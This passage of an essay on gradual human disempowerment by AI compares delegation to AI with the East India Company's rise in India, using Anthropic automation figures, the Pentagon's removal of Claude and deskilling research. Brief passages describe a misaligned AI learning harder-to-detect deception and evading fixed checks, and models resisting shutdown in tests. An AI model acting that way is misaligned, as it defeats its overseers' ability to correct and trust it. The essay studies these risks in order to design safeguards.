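Institutions might not correct the problem. According to Kulveit and colleagues, institutions serve people largely because they depend on them. A state needs its citizens' taxes, and even a dictatorship needs soldiers who could refuse to fire. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can pay less attention to them. A state funded by taxes from AI companies might also pay less attention to its citizens. Even if it supported everyone who had lost their job, they would be relying on a government that no longer needed them.

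In Bales's terms, this would be disenfranchisement without domination, at least at first, because no one would be exercising control. It could still lead to incapacitation if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy.

The evidence for it is mainly current incentives and historical analogies. Companies already lobby against AI rules for profit, and states already compete over AI for strategic advantage. But projecting these incentives forward assumes that people go along with them. *Why do we need social singularity?*, the most detailed critique, published in August 2026, disputes that assumption. It argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but almost none that slows them down. People interpret what is happening to them, organise, and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023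 partly over AI. Institutions in the European Union, China and the United States also differ so much that AI is unlikely to spread through all of them in the same way.

The paper's title refers to the possibility that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives, and so redirect or halt it. On this view, if many people believed that AI would disempower them, their belief might help prevent it.

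Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argue that people would "not necessarily" notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, because profits from AI can buy political influence. They also suggest that a state with advanced AI could detect and suppress unrest before it became dangerous. This second reply applies only late in the process, when the state already has such systems and is willing to use them against its citizens. It does not explain why people would fail to resist earlier, when strikes and elections still work.

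The critique makes a smooth, worldwide slide into powerlessness seem less likely, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. By its own account, the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and today's protests are too small to stop AI. Google's employees forced the company out of Project Maven, but Palantir took its place. Resistance was also common in India, where Mir Kasim went to war and Awadh rebelled in 1857, but the British won both times. A protest against one company or ruler leaves competitors free to step in, so to make much difference, it would have to change the rules for all of them.

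### What follows for resisting it

If the encroacher is a company, a government can threaten it or make a deal. Schelling distinguishes deterrence, a threat meant to stop someone from starting something, from compellence, a threat meant to make someone act. Compellence is usually harder because the pressure has to continue until the other side gives way, but it can work without violence. When French troops occupied an Italian valley in 1945, President Truman stopped supplying the French army until they withdrew. Parliament had similar leverage over the East India Company in 1773, when the Company needed a loan, and used it to impose some supervision. AI companies want government contracts and permission to build data centres, which governments can withhold.

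The companies will respond, though. They can hire lobbyists, fund candidates or redesign a product so that a rule no longer covers it. A misaligned AI could respond in ways that are harder to see. If its developers penalise every deception they detect, it may learn to deceive them in ways that are harder to detect. Bargaining with it would be possible in principle, but people would need something it wanted and a way to hold it to its promises. The East India Company made a series of written promises to the rulers of Awadh and still annexed their state.

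Competition has no leader who could be threatened or bribed, or who would study a safeguard to find its weak point. But if the law required a named person to approve the release of every new model, competition would give every company a reason to make its approver sign quickly, even if nobody set out to corrupt her. The rule therefore has to bind all the competitors at once, and someone has to check that approval still involves a real review.

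Confusing the two situations would lead to the wrong response. If a government blames one company for the effects of competition, it may punish that company and then see another take over its customers. If it treats a misaligned AI as market pressure, it may install a fixed set of checks that the AI can learn to get around. At present the evidence for competitive pressure is much stronger than the evidence for a misaligned AI with a lasting plan, but the second possibility is serious enough that safeguards should work even if it is true.

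Pistillo and colleagues suggest an unannounced test with flawed proposals, which would help against both hurried reviewing and a misaligned agent. Schelling similarly advised a defender who cannot guard every point to place an occasional booby trap at random. If a company kept changing the flaws and the timing, a misaligned agent would have less chance to learn which of its own proposals would get through.

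## Does the faster pace make the handover easier to notice or harder to stop?

A direct comparison of speed is misleading about both the East India Company and AI. The Company took 165 years to get from its charter to the diwani, while Claude took six months to go from leading under 1 per cent of Anthropic's research and development to leading 26 per cent. On those figures, AI is more than 300 times faster.

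For most of the 165 years between its charter and the diwani, the Company was a trading firm with a few coastal settlements. If we count from the charter, we should count AI from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field under that name, which makes 70 years so far. Plassey is a fairer starting point for Bengal, and it came only eight years before the diwani. The endpoints also differ, because the diwani was a legal right over a whole function of government, while people still approve the work that Claude leads.

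| Change | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From Plassey to the diwani | 1757–1765 | 8 years |
| From the diwani to the Company's own officers running Bengal's revenue | 1765–1772 | 7 years |
| From Awadh's first alliance to the loss of half its territory | 1765–1801 | 36 years |
| Project Maven, from labelling video to a permanent programme | 2017–2026 | 9 years |
| Claude's share of new code at Anthropic, from low single digits to over 80 per cent | February 2025–May 2026 | 15 months |
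| Research and development led by Claude, from under 1 to 26 per cent | February–August 2026 | 6 months |

The American armed forces have moved at about the speed of the Company in Bengal. Albania's government has been slower still. Its AI minister had made no decisions fourteen months after taking the title. Public bodies need budgets, legal authority and retrained staff before they can delegate much, while a researcher at Anthropic needs only to type a request.

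Delegation to AI is clearly faster than colonial encroachment where an organisation can change its own habits without asking anyone. New models then let everyone hand over more at once. According to Anthropic, its best model in March 2024 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later its successor could complete tasks that take twelve hours, 180 times as long. The East India Company could not improve all its regiments overnight, and it had to negotiate with each Indian state separately.

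### Why delegation can speed up as it proceeds

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out a limit on how much faster a program could run on many processors. Some steps have to wait for earlier ones, so the program takes at least as long as those steps, however fast the rest becomes. If a share *p* of a job becomes almost instantaneous, the whole job can run at most 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. Pistillo and colleagues apply this rule, known as Amdahl's law, to AI research, where people do the slow steps.

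Suppose a job has ten consecutive stages, each of which takes a person one hour. A team that does one job at a time finishes one every ten hours. If AI takes over one stage and does it in almost no time, the job takes nine hours and the team's output rises by 11 per cent. The fifth handover cuts the job from six hours to five and raises output by 20 per cent. The ninth cuts it from two hours to one and raises output by 100 per cent.

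Each handover in this example saves one hour, but the gain in speed grows because that hour is a larger share of the time left. A manager who resists the first handover loses very little, but one who resists the ninth works at half the speed of a competitor who accepts it. The last stages are also likely to be the ones people most wanted to keep, such as deciding whether the result is good enough to use.

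The arithmetic leaves out two reasons to keep human reviewers. First, the last reviewer is worth more when the team works faster. If one job in a hundred contains a serious flaw, a team that finishes ten times as many jobs will produce ten times as many flaws. Second, the team could hire more reviewers to check several jobs at once. Each job would still take an hour to review, but one person would no longer limit total output. Keeping or adding reviewers costs money immediately, though, while the flaws they prevent might not have shown up for months.

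The figure of 80 per cent for the share of session time Claude spends waiting for people comes from Anthropic's workplace study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). By the formula, removing all of that waiting would make a session at most five times as fast, unless Claude itself gets quicker. Halving the waits would make it only about 1.7 times as fast, so most of the gain comes from removing the last part of the waiting, when hardly any human involvement remains.

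The ceiling applies to a session, not to Anthropic's research as a whole. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A researcher with six agents can leave five idle and lose nothing if the sixth is doing the urgent work. Computing power is another bottleneck, and removing people from the work doesn't relieve it. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that if the world's most brilliant people worked at one AI company with a hundredth of its computing power, they would probably make less progress than the company makes today.

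*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offers a guess that overall AI progress would roughly double if staff worked five times as fast. This suggests that a company would gain much less from removing people than the session figure implies. The company might still remove them, since a lead of even a few months is valuable if AI systems are about to help build their successors.

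The pressure on human attention is already visible at Anthropic. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents there first worked more hours than people in March 2026, and six times as many by August. Hochstein relays the study's estimate that reading a week of their agents' output would take staff 12 hours in marketing and communications and 424 hours in engineering and research, although a week has only 168. Much of that output presumably needs no reading, but somebody has to decide which parts do.

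Some employees now also let AI decide which of their agents' requests they see. One engineer complained that the agents report trivial problems with the same alarm as serious ones, and staff have tried building another agent to sort the requests. This is a sensible response to 424 hours of reading, but it is also how Amdahl's law would lead us to expect delegation to spread. Managing agents, including this kind of sorting, grew from 10 to 22 per cent of employees' interactive sessions with Claude.

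### Who sees the before and the after

People who lose control quickly have one advantage, because they remember how things were. *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries*, a 1995 paper by the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly, describes what happens without that memory. Each generation of scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measured losses from there, so an enormous decline over a century could go unnoticed. Pauly mentioned a colleague's grandfather who, in the 1920s, was annoyed by bluefin tuna getting caught in his mackerel nets off Denmark. By the time Pauly wrote, the tuna had gone from those waters, and a young scientist would have had no reason to count their absence as a loss.

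Awadh declined slowly enough for people's sense of what was normal to change. Wajid Ali Shah, its last king, was born in 1822, twenty-one years after Saadat Ali gave up half the country. He had never known an Awadh with its full territory or an army that could defend it, so the half he inherited would have seemed to him like the whole kingdom.

Anyone who joined Anthropic before 2025 has worked there both before and after the change. Two employees quoted in the company's essay on AI building itself recognize that their work is different now. One said about five months had passed since they last wrote any code. The other described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

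The advantage may not last long, because a baseline can also shift through staff turnover. A programmer hired in 2027 will start with agents writing nearly all the code, and will have to take older colleagues' word for what people used to check. Anthropic has hired fewer beginners, which slows this down, since experienced recruits remember how they worked elsewhere. But Hochstein notes that if the whole industry did the same, eventually nobody would be left who had learned the work by doing it, because senior engineers start out as junior ones.

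Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues instead that people would not notice in time. Institutions would treat human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and remove it gradually, with a rational defence for each step, and the loss would be irreversible by the time anyone saw it. This argument depends on the process being gradual. If the large changes happen within a few years, it is harder to claim that nobody could see them.

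*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll, published on 8 October 2026, in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the speed was about right, and 8 per cent said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while only about half thought the same of promoting innovation. In a September Quinnipiac poll, which Our World in Data included in a November comparison of surveys, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

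These polls are better evidence that people are worried about AI than that they have noticed the handover. A person can say AI is moving too fast because they are worried about data centres or their job, without knowing who approves an experiment at Anthropic or a target at Central Command. A Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the AP was mainly concerned that self-driving trucks would replace him. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* described gradual disempowerment to a general audience in October, and the headline writer could assume that readers did not know the idea. The answer about human control is the closest to the subject, but respondents could give it without having to act on it.

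People who see the handover from inside have not stopped it either. Pistillo and colleagues list an open statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own call to pace AI development in September. That same month, Anthropic wrote that it expected its figures on AI-led research to shift if companies coordinated on a slower pace. This implies that the company sees the handover and would act differently if its rivals did too.

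Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would stop the process, mostly because they would struggle to coordinate, and the events of 2026 suggest that coordinating is harder than noticing. The same was true in India. Murshid Quli Khan objected to the trade grant of 1717 immediately, and Saadat Ali understood Wellesley's demands well enough to offer to abdicate. The rulers of Awadh often had years between demands, so more time alone would not have saved them.

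### Institutions that keep their own timetable

A society needs institutions to turn worry into a decision, and most of these were designed for slower events. Technology overtook the European Union's AI Act, for example, before the law applied. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, with rules that depended mainly on what a system was for, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and could do both, along with many other tasks. Lawmakers had to add separate duties for general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal.

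The Europeans did repair their law before it applied, but the repair concerned models that companies sell, and by August 2025 the companies had already started using coding agents internally. Pistillo and colleagues observe that companies' published reports cover individual models at release, so they do not show how much of its research a company has handed over to AI. Existing and proposed laws largely do not require anyone to disclose that. The time between the Commission's proposal and the start of the new duties was at least eight times as long as Claude's share of leadership at Anthropic took to go from almost nothing to a quarter.

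Courts are slow for good reasons, including the right of both sides to be heard. Two DOGE employees went through the NEH's grants in about three weeks, and the final judgment against them took another thirteen months. A judge suspended some of the grant terminations after three months, which is quick for a court, but the NEH's normal review had stopped working long before then.

Elections are more rigid because in most presidential systems nobody can call them early. Americans next choose a president in November 2028, eight months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. Even then, a voter who wanted slower AI might not know whom to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but few respondents thought either party would handle it better. Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage, and a faster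 legislature would not necessarily change that policy choice.

Governments can act quickly when they agree that there is an emergency. Britain's Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in March 2020, six days after ministers introduced it. There are signs of some urgency about AI too. In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended requiring companies to report how automated their research is, about two months after Anthropic first published such figures voluntarily. But a recommendation is still several steps from a law, and when decisions are handed over gradually, there is rarely a day when everyone agrees that an emergency has begun.

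Sahoo proposes making some institutions slow on purpose by requiring people to deliberate on high-impact decisions even when AI could make them faster, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they never do it. In Sahoo's simulations, milder safeguards, such as registers for contesting decisions, delay an irreversible loss of human capacity from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but don't prevent it. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how quickly skills decay, and Sahoo had no real institution to test them against, so the forecast is weaker than the argument that people need practice. But by Amdahl's law, the required deliberation would take up a larger share of the total time as AI takes over and speeds up other stages, so legislators would come under growing pressure to add exceptions.

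Companies can also be slow to act on a problem they have noticed. In the OpenAI incident, stopping an agent took hours longer than flagging it. Pistillo and colleagues consider a company whose staff read about 50 transcripts a week. If one incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewing them all at that rate would take about 100 weeks. The reviewers would surely work faster in a crisis, and they could stop the agents before reading everything, but nobody outside the company knows how much faster they could work.

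One way to avoid institutional delay is to make the slow decision in advance. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent before the last part of the trading day. Regulators debated such rules after the crash of 1987, so exchanges can now halt trading without a new debate. For AI, Pistillo and colleagues similarly suggest that governments treat a growing delay between a flag and its resolution as an alarm. A legislature could decide beforehand what should happen in response.

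A stock index is public, but AI companies control nearly all the figures that an AI alarm would use. METR had unusual access to Anthropic and still could not publish most of its best evidence. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check on how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety dropped out of the assessment midway. A government that relied on voluntary figures could lack the one it needed just as the delays began to grow.

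## Can the handover be reversed by switching AI off?

The obvious response to an alarm is to switch the AI off. No Nawab after Buxar had that option with the Company's army. Some AI models have resisted shutdown in tests, but in ordinary use the people running an AI system can generally stop it. Their harder problem is getting the work done once it is off.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, power over a machine is not enough for control. They give the example of a farmer who stays hungry after a great harvest because he cannot cook. An insurer that has let AI settle its claims for five years would be in a similar position, because it could switch the system off but would then have nobody settling claims.

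An off switch would let the insurer stop the system, but to take the work back, the insurer would also need people or other tools able to settle claims. It would need to know what the system had been doing, including practices that nobody wrote down, such as which hospitals' bills it queried. And it would have to be willing to accept slower service while its rivals carried on with AI.

### The order to remove Claude

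In 2026 the Pentagon, which had unusual power over the supplier, tried to remove an AI system from important work. The system was Anthropic's Claude, then the only AI model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, but the Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses".

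On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either exclude it from defence work as a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The threat to compel supply suggests that the department valued Claude highly. A senior official had admitted that month that competing models "are just behind" for specialised government work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026).

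Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months. Hegseth confirmed the six-month limit, which would have ended on 27 August. The United States went to war with Iran the day after the order, while its targeting platform, Maven, was still using Claude.

Civilian agencies dropped Claude within days. The federal personnel office blocked it that same Friday, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. In many of these offices, Claude was probably an assistant that staff opened when they wanted help, so blocking access was enough to remove it. Even so, on 2 March, after the ban, the health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

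The Pentagon needed much longer. In early March its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told commanders to remove Anthropic's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence, within 180 days, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. She allowed exemptions "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month to start moving operations in Iran off Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

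Davies's first memo implied a deadline of 2 September, but on 2 April she issued an almost identical one that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. The main change in wording was that she no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable risk. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own order, which was less than a page long.

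Nobody had a complete list of where Claude was running, so the Pentagon could hardly know everything Claude did. Software companies build on one another's products, and people using an application may not know that it relies on Claude. In July the Air Force's research laboratory asked its contractors to search their systems for Claude and report by 1 August, five months after Hegseth's announcement.

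### Resistance and replacement

Many users did not want to give Claude up. A contractor told Reuters, in a report carried by Air Force Times in March, that career IT staff hated the decision because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of another federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle. Developers would lose the agents they had created to search large amounts of data. Maven relied on prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of it.

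In a few cases, people took the work back. In one small example, an official said that staff were now using Microsoft Excel to search datasets that Claude used to search for them. The official considered the change wasteful.

Installing a different model is simple, according to a source close to Palantir in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but learning how the new model fails takes longer. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies automation bias, worried that the risk of trusting the machine too much would rise slightly at first. Users had learned by trial and error which of Claude's answers needed a second look. With a new model, they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made different ones. Changing suppliers can therefore temporarily weaken the human check, even though the same people still give approval.

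Emil Michael, the research chief who had described the department as dependent on one vendor, predicted in March that the disruption would be "minimal" because the other models fitted into similar workflows. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that OpenAI's models were in use by then. The chief executive of one contractor had warned that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

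Michael was closer to right about the time. On 10 September he told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. But he had an obvious interest in saying so, and in March a contractor had complained that Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

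The courts did not stop the removal. On 27 August, the day Hegseth's six months ran out, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. But the judge noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI vendor. A month later, an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in a parallel case, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

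On 11 October Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on television that Claude had "already been replaced", with no operational impact. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) lists the successors as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models, which a customer can run on its own computers. Only days earlier, the BBC had reported that Claude was still in Maven, which conflicts with Michael's statement in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". The two accounts might refer to different parts of a large platform, but neither Michael nor Sankar has published anything that would settle it. If Sankar is right, the Pentagon replaced its main AI supplier in about seven and a half months, during a war, and missed its original deadline by a few weeks.

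### The supplier changed, but AI kept the work

During those months the Pentagon became more committed to Maven. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg's memo making it a permanent programme came three days after Davies's first removal memo. CSIS reported that the 2027 budget request included $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, and estimated that Maven had roughly 80,000 users. Hegseth objected to a supplier that wanted to restrict how the military used AI, but he did not propose returning any of the work to people.

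Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. If the 50 planners worked eight hours a day for ten days, they needed 4,000 hours. To return this work to people and keep the new pace, the Pentagon would need about 1,000 planners, even assuming the work could be divided evenly among them. Sankar's company sells the software, so the real time saving may be smaller. But even if it were a tenth as large, the Pentagon would need 100 planners for every one it uses now.

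The Pentagon had the power to stop Claude. Michael had warned in an internal memo that Anthropic might disable the model during an operation, but the government later backed away from that argument. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon was running it.

The Pentagon's willingness to accept a loss of capability was tested much less, because other companies offered models that were nearly as good. One official told Vincent, though, that 20 minutes with Claude at home could do what took four hours on government systems. Most of that gap seems to come from restrictions on the government's general-purpose AI platform, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to their email. The example is therefore better evidence of the effects of limiting AI than of the effects of losing Claude.

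Having several suppliers gives the Pentagon valuable protection against losing any one of them, but it does little to reduce the Pentagon's dependence on AI and may even deepen it. If one company's model fails or its owner objects to a war, another company can take over within months, so the Pentagon will have even less reason to keep planners who can work without AI.

### Can people still do the work?

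Some of the best evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system in late 2021. Once the system was in place, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used AI, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

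Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). After it was introduced, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent) when working without it. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The result may not be entirely due to lost skill. The study was observational, so something else could have changed between the two periods. The doctors were busier in the second period, when the total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired doctors may miss more. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. This suggests that the workload or the mix of patients had changed, or that the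 AI helped less than its makers hoped. The study also does not show whether the doctors would have recovered after a month without the system.

Loss of skill is still a plausible part of the explanation. In an eye-tracking experiment published in 2022, Troya and colleagues found that endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was marking polyps. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the marks might search less thoroughly without them.

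In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots, who were used to flying with automation, in a Boeing 747 simulator without it. Most could still scan the instruments and handle the controls reasonably well. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. If that pattern holds elsewhere, judgement may fade sooner than manual technique, which would make it harder for people to take back decisions from AI.

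Hospitals can at least measure the problem by having doctors work without AI on some days and comparing the results. The Pentagon could do the same by running an exercise with Maven switched off and counting how many sound targets its staff prepare in a day.

### GPT-4o

Users can object strongly when a company withdraws an AI model. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT's menu, including GPT-4o, which some people had built their work around and others treated as a companion. These users protested online, and within about a day chief executive Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. He later called the sudden withdrawal a mistake.

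OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o again on 13 February 2026, this time after about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. Some of them objected again, but the company went ahead.

OpenAI had complete technical control over GPT-4o and had a newer model to replace it. But in August it was unwilling to upset paying customers, who could easily switch to Anthropic or Google. By February most of those customers had moved to newer models, so retiring the old one risked losing far fewer of them. As at the Pentagon, one AI model replaced another, and people did not go back to doing the work themselves.

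A government that withdrew a popular AI service would face similar pressure from voters. Australia could end Robodebt once it chose to, but few people who received its letters would have campaigned to keep it. It would be harder to withdraw an AI adviser that helped millions of people with their taxes, even if officials had good evidence that it was slowly replacing the tax office's judgement. It would be harder still if other countries kept their AI advisers and processed returns in minutes. Neither the Pentagon nor OpenAI had to give up AI while its rivals kept it.

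### What could Awadh's ruler have cancelled?

In 1773 Shuja-ud-daula could plausibly have stopped paying for the Company's brigade and sent it home. He would have risked facing the Marathas alone and offending the Company, which had beaten him at Buxar, but he still had his own soldiers to rely on.

By 1781 Awadh needed the Company's consent to send troops back, and by 1801 Saadat Ali had almost no way out of the arrangement except abdicating. Awadh lost much of its ability to defend itself before it lost all say over how many Company troops it hired. For part of the 1780s, it could formally have sent them away, but doing so would have been ruinous. An organisation that uses AI could reach the same position if it stops hiring and training people who can do the work, even if its off switch still works.

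Delegation to AI is easier to undo than colonial rule in some important ways. Anthropic had no troops in Washington, and the Pentagon could bring in competitors within months. An organisation can also keep records of what an AI system did, whereas in Bengal much of the knowledge of who owed what was in the heads of local tax officials. However, such records do not necessarily explain the AI's decisions.

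A customer can also switch an AI system off for a day, see what goes wrong, and switch it on again. No Nawab could send the Company's troops away for a week to find out how his own army managed. A hospital could schedule regular colonoscopy sessions without AI, and an insurer could have its staff settle a random sample of claims unaided. Both would lose some speed, and the hospital might miss a few adenomas that the AI would have caught. But these drills would keep the staff in practice and show managers early whether they could still do without the system.

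Delegation to AI may be harder to reverse where AI does many jobs at once. The East India Company's troops fought for Awadh, but they did not write its letters or keep its accounts. An insurer that wanted to take back its claims work could try to hire experienced assessors from a competitor. But if every insurer had automated in the same five years, it would find few people who had settled a claim recently.

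## Can people who gain from every step still end up worse off?

Some Indians gained from the East India Company's rise, and a few of those who gained most later lost most of what they had. They seem a closer comparison for people who delegate decisions to AI than Awadh's taxpayers, who had to pay for the Company's troops whether they wanted them or not. An insurer that automates its claims, for example, saves money, and its customers get paid sooner. People who benefit from each step can in principle stop when the benefits run out, but the Indians' losses suggest that this may not always protect them.

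### The Company's local partners

In 1972 the British historian Ronald Robinson asked how "a handful of European pro-consuls" had controlled the large societies of Asia and Africa. He answered that local people did most of the work. European powers sent few officials and soldiers overseas, so they depended on local rulers, merchants, clerks and troops who found it worthwhile to cooperate. In Robinson's theory of collaboration, these bargains created the empires and kept them running, and the empires ended when the bargains broke down. According to *Informal Empire*, collaboration also let Britain dominate countries it never annexed.

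Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues, in *Cooperation and Empire*, think Robinson paid too much attention to elites and divided colonisers from colonised too sharply. They prefer the word "cooperation" for most of these dealings, because "collaboration" suggests treason against nations that did not yet exist. They reserve "collaboration" for people who served an empire knowing that it would wreck their own society's institutions. Ghulam Husain Khan, whose family had served the Mughals and the Nawabs of Bengal, offered his services to the British in the 1770s. He also described how Company officials were draining Bengal's wealth and doubted that they would ever understand its customs. He evidently saw the damage and took the work anyway, though his refusal alone would hardly have prevented it.

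The Jagat Seths, Bengal's leading bankers, had much more influence. They received the province's revenue, minted its coins and sent its annual payment to Delhi, according to Banglapedia's *Jagat Sheth*. Their ties to the English went back to at least 1652, when the firm made a loan to the Company's station at Patna, according to *The 'Great Firm' Theory of the Decline of the Mughal Empire* (Leonard, 1979). A related family firm gave credit to the embassy that obtained the trade grant of 1717, after other leading bankers in Delhi had refused.

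By 1757 the head of the Seth banking family feared that Siraj-ud-daula would seize its fortune. The National Army Museum's *Battle of Plassey* describes how the Seths and Clive secretly offered the throne to Mir Jafar. The family also gave the English large sums before and after the battle. Siding with the English was reasonable, because Nawabs were dangerous to bankers. Mir Kasim, a later Nawab, had two of the leading Seths killed in 1763.

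The Company came to need the Seths less, though it did them no violence. Under Clive's settlement of 1765, a Seth held one of three keys to the treasury, and the Company's claims took priority over the old debts owed to the family. The Company stopped the Seths' ministerial allowance in 1770 and moved the treasury to Calcutta in 1772 (Banglapedia gives 1773), after which the family no longer served as its bankers. One of the Seths asked Warren Hastings to restore the family's hereditary office, but received robes of honour instead.

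Leonard argues that Indian bankers elsewhere had much the same experience. In the Madras region in the 1780s, the principal bankers resisted together by refusing to guarantee landholders' tax payments, which the Company still relied on. This delayed the Company's reforms but did not stop them. Other historians dispute Leonard's larger claim that the bankers' change of allegiance brought down the Mughal empire, but the story of the Seths does not depend on that claim.

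Other people who gained from the East India Company's rule did better. *An Economic History of India 1707–1857* concludes that the Company's state helped merchants and harmed warlords, and that merchants and bankers supported the British in 1857. It also finds that the lives of ordinary rural people did not change profoundly. That may be a fair judgement about a century and a half, but it does not describe what Bengali families went through in the famine of 1770.

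The Company's rise benefited some local people, but they were mostly not the ones it harmed. A banker who lent to the Company earned interest, while a weaver or a soldier of the Nawab got nothing and had no say in the loan. With AI, the gainers and losers overlap much more. An engineer at Anthropic gets her work done sooner and also loses some control over it. The overlap is still far from complete. Australians who received Robodebt letters gained nothing from the scheme, and a beginner whom a software company no longer hires gains nothing from the company's use of AI.

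When the same people both gain and lose, they can refuse in a way the weaver could not. But they may be less inclined to, because they can't point to anything that anyone has taken from them.

### The self-torturer

*The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990), by the philosopher Warren Quinn, describes how a single person could bring disaster on himself through a series of choices. A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he can try out the settings, and then he must either stay at his current one or move up by one permanently. Each move up earns him $10,000.

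Neighbouring settings are so close that he cannot feel the difference, so each week he seems to have good reason to take the money. At the highest settings he is in such pain that he would gladly return his whole fortune to get back to 0, but the device cannot be turned down. He preferred each setting to the one below it, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000.

Quinn's solution was for the man to choose a sensible stopping point before he starts and keep to it, even though one more step will still look attractive when he gets there.

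Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy replied in *Self Torture and Group Beneficence* (1997) that Quinn's argument goes wrong earlier, when it treats a difference the man cannot detect as no reason to stop. Arithmetic supports them. A thousand steps pay $10 million, so if he would give up more than that to be rid of the pain, the average step does more than $10,000 worth of harm, whether or not he can feel it. Defenders of Quinn can answer that pain is how something feels, so a difference nobody can feel is not extra pain. But then the agony at setting 1,000 is hard to explain.

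Quinn would advise someone delegating to AI to set a limit in advance, while the reply suggests measuring the losses better. A tax office could do both. If it lets software settle one more kind of case each month and only compares each month with the last, it may never see a reason to stop. It would learn more by comparing its present position with where it started.

Quinn stipulates that the high settings are agony, so his story shows that a series of attractive steps can end badly, but it gives no reason to think that delegation to AI will. An organisation can also usually take decisions back from AI, though how hard this is depends on how much skill its staff have lost.

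### Ten firms

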